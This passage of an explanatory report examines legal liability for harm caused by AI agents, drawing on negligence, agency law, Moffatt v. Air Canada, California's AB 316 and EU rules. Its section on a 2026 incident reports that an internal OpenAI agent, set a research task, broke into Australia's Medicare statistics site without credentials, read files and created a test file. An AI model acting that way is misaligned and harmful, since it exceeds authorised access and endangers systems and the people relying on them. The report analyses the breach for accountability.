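Clark has no contract with the AI developer or the mailing company, but the charity does and may be able to claim from them. A claim against the developer may have little chance if the developer's terms make users responsible for correctness, as the terms of many AI coding tools do. If the finance manager was careless, the charity would normally be liable as her employer.

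How the work was planned and checked matters most in negligence claims. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, a claimant in California must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, a causal link and damage. In its example, a company skips recommended safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car then reaches an unmarked road closure and accelerates instead of stopping, injuring a pedestrian. The company is liable because a reasonable developer would have tested for road closures, which are a foreseeable hazard.

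By the same reasoning, a court would ask whether a careful charity would have let an agent merge donors with the same name but different addresses. It would matter little that the agent wrote the plan if a careful manager would have read its ten lines. Records of checks would help the charity only if those checks could have caught this kind of mistake. Clark would also have difficulties, because courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, and she knew how much she had given.

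### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the US and Britain, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American law that Kolt draws on, requires both parties to be persons, which includes companies, governments and anything else that can legally hold rights and owe obligations. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", not as persons. Under the Restatement, then, the charity's AI agent is a tool, as its spreadsheet is.

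The Restatement limits this position with the words "at present", and scholars disagree about it. Some argue that agency law suits software well because it already deals with agents who use discretion and depart from their instructions. Others worry that treating software as a legal agent could let users escape liability when an AI system does something unexpected, because a principal generally isn't liable for acts outside the agent's authority. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI systems.

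Kolt proposes a more practical way to divide liability among the developer, the deployer and the user, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Who could have prevented it depends partly on who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design or operation. In the charity's case, the developer could have tested how its agent handles people with the same name, and the charity could have reviewed the merges.

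Kolt also draws on agency law for ideas about how AI agents should behave. Human agents must interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes ask for clarification, and inform their principal of facts that bear on their duties. Software can't owe these duties, but a developer could build an agent to report such facts, including that the two Susan Clarks lived in different towns.

Agency law also makes principals liable for their own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent, but only for harm that was foreseeable. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI systems. Such a rule could apply to a charity that gave harmless instructions but chose an agent it had never tested on donor records.

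The rules on subagents are stricter than current practice with AI. An agent can hand the job to someone else only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency and it can't reach the principal. An agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

If these rules governed the charity's mailing, the mailing company would have needed the charity's consent before passing the donor list to a data-cleaning service, and would have been responsible for the 300 lost receipts. But the mailing company might count as an independent supplier rather than an agent, in which case its contract would matter more. The Restatement acknowledges that such roles are often unclear and can change during a transaction.

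### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a widely discussed ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered harm from a company's automated system. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within a week. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

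Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though that wording is the tribunal's, not the airline's.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The damages should have been C$670.88 by his own figures, because the decision understates what Moffatt paid by C$10 and overstates one of the reduced fares by C$10.

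The ruling has little authority as precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal that decided the case on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed automated tools.

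Air Canada's defence was also incomplete, because the airline relied on contract terms without supplying them and gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Since the claim was for negligence, a company with records of thorough testing might do better. But Rivers said the airline was responsible for all the information on its site, which leaves less room for such a defence.

Checking mattered in the decision, because the airline had to take care that its information was accurate and the customer didn't have to compare one page with another. It didn't matter who had written the chatbot's answer or decided how it should find one. Clark would be in a weaker position than Moffatt, because she could have spotted the error herself, whereas an ordinary passenger can't know an airline's refund policy.

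### California bars the autonomy defence

California has since barred one version of this defence. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

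Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people or companies were at fault. If the charity were in California, it couldn't argue in its defence that the agent had merged the donors autonomously, but it could argue that the mailing company was partly to blame or that Clark should have noticed the error.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability (liability without fault) and exclude arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The final text resolves most of this objection by expressly allowing evidence on foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the pedestrian in the navigation example would still have to show flaws in the software's design or testing.

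It is harder to separate the barred argument from the permitted ones. "The agent decided this by itself" isn't a defence, but "no reasonable charity could have foreseen this" can be, and a defendant might use the same log of the agent's decisions to support both. The September 2025 analysis offers courts little guidance, since it describes the autonomy defence as untested and the bill as largely preemptive.

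In California, a defendant can't escape liability just because the AI system divided the task into steps. Evidence about who checked the work is still relevant because it can show that the defendant took reasonable care or that someone else failed to.

### Defective software in Europe

In the European Union, a person harmed by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which member states carry out through national law, counts software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), the directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December.

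A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses and how any ability to keep learning affects it. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

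A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if a software update within its control caused the defect. It also can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

However, the directive covers only these harms to individuals: death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It wouldn't cover Clark's fine, which was caused by a wrong tax receipt, or a company's loss of a booking database that its agent deleted. Someone whose agent erased the family photographs from a home computer might have a claim.

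Liability could depend on who decomposed the task, although the directive doesn't mention decomposition. If an agent produces a dangerous plan from a reasonable request, the plan is evidence that the product is unsafe. If the user wrote the plan and the agent followed it, a defect is harder to show, unless a safe product would have refused or given a warning.

The directive is clearer about failures to check. Suppose a landlord approves a defective agent's plan without reading it, the agent turns off the building's heating in winter, and a tenant falls ill. The landlord's failure doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the tenant, though national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the landlord. If the person who carelessly approved the plan is the one hurt, a court can reduce or refuse compensation.

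The EU's AI Act sets duties for organisations that build or use high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint qualified supervisors with the authority and support they need. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

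Both articles require that people can supervise the system, whoever divided up the task, and Article 26 makes the organisation responsible for choosing suitable supervisors. Preparing donors' receipts almost certainly isn't a high-risk use. Where the Act does apply, breaking it could also affect a claim for compensation, because under the liability directive courts presume a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

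### An agent that went beyond its task

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare site. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

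| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the site |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the site offline |
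| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announced it |
| 23 November | A minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it |

An earlier report, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, dates the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was more critical of the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

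Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The company had also apologised publicly to Australians. These admissions mainly concern how OpenAI handled the breach afterwards. OpenAI said of the breach itself that its models "took actions we did not intend", which isn't an admission of legal fault.

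Identifying who should answer for this agent is unusually easy, because OpenAI developed it, ran it and gave it the task, with no customer or supplier to share the blame. But the task was harmless, and the agent chose the method. Computer-crime laws often require that a person intended the access or knew it was unauthorised, which would be hard to show for someone who had only asked for research on medical spending.

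A negligence claim wouldn't require that intention. The government could argue that a careful company wouldn't give an agent access to real websites without the usual safeguards. OpenAI could reply that nobody had foreseen a break-in during ordinary research. That reply would be stronger for the June incident than for later ones, because OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Even a successful claim might recover little beyond the cost of the investigation and repairs.

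Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, the operators of the Medicare site would bear some responsibility, because their server accepted the agent's instructions. Courts are unlikely to excuse an intruder just because the victim's security was weak, though they might reduce the compensation. Burgess adds that evidence of negligent operating policies could shift the balance of blame.

No court has ruled on the breach so far. In October the government was still considering whether it had broken Australian law, and whether to introduce a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. By late November, Information Age reported that the case had led to a taskforce and a rapid review and had strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting duty would help where liability rules can't, because victims can't sue over a breach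 they don't know about. Kwon agreed that this breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.

### Professional rules that name a human

Some professions and projects avoid disputes about autonomy by requiring a person to answer for each piece of work. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, accepts code written with AI help under such a rule. Each contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and AI agents may not add that line. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, make sure it meets the licensing rules and take full responsibility for it.

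The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on AI output without suitable independent checking may breach the duty of competence. The amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who manage or supervise others must also set clear policies on AI use and make sure people follow them. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules.

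The duties under both sets of rules are the same whether the human or the AI system divided up the work. A lawyer can let an AI system plan the research for a court filing, but still has to check that the cited cases exist. Outsiders usually can't claim compensation just because someone broke a professional rule. But a court may use such rules as evidence of what a careful professional would have done, which makes a skipped check harder to defend in a negligence case.
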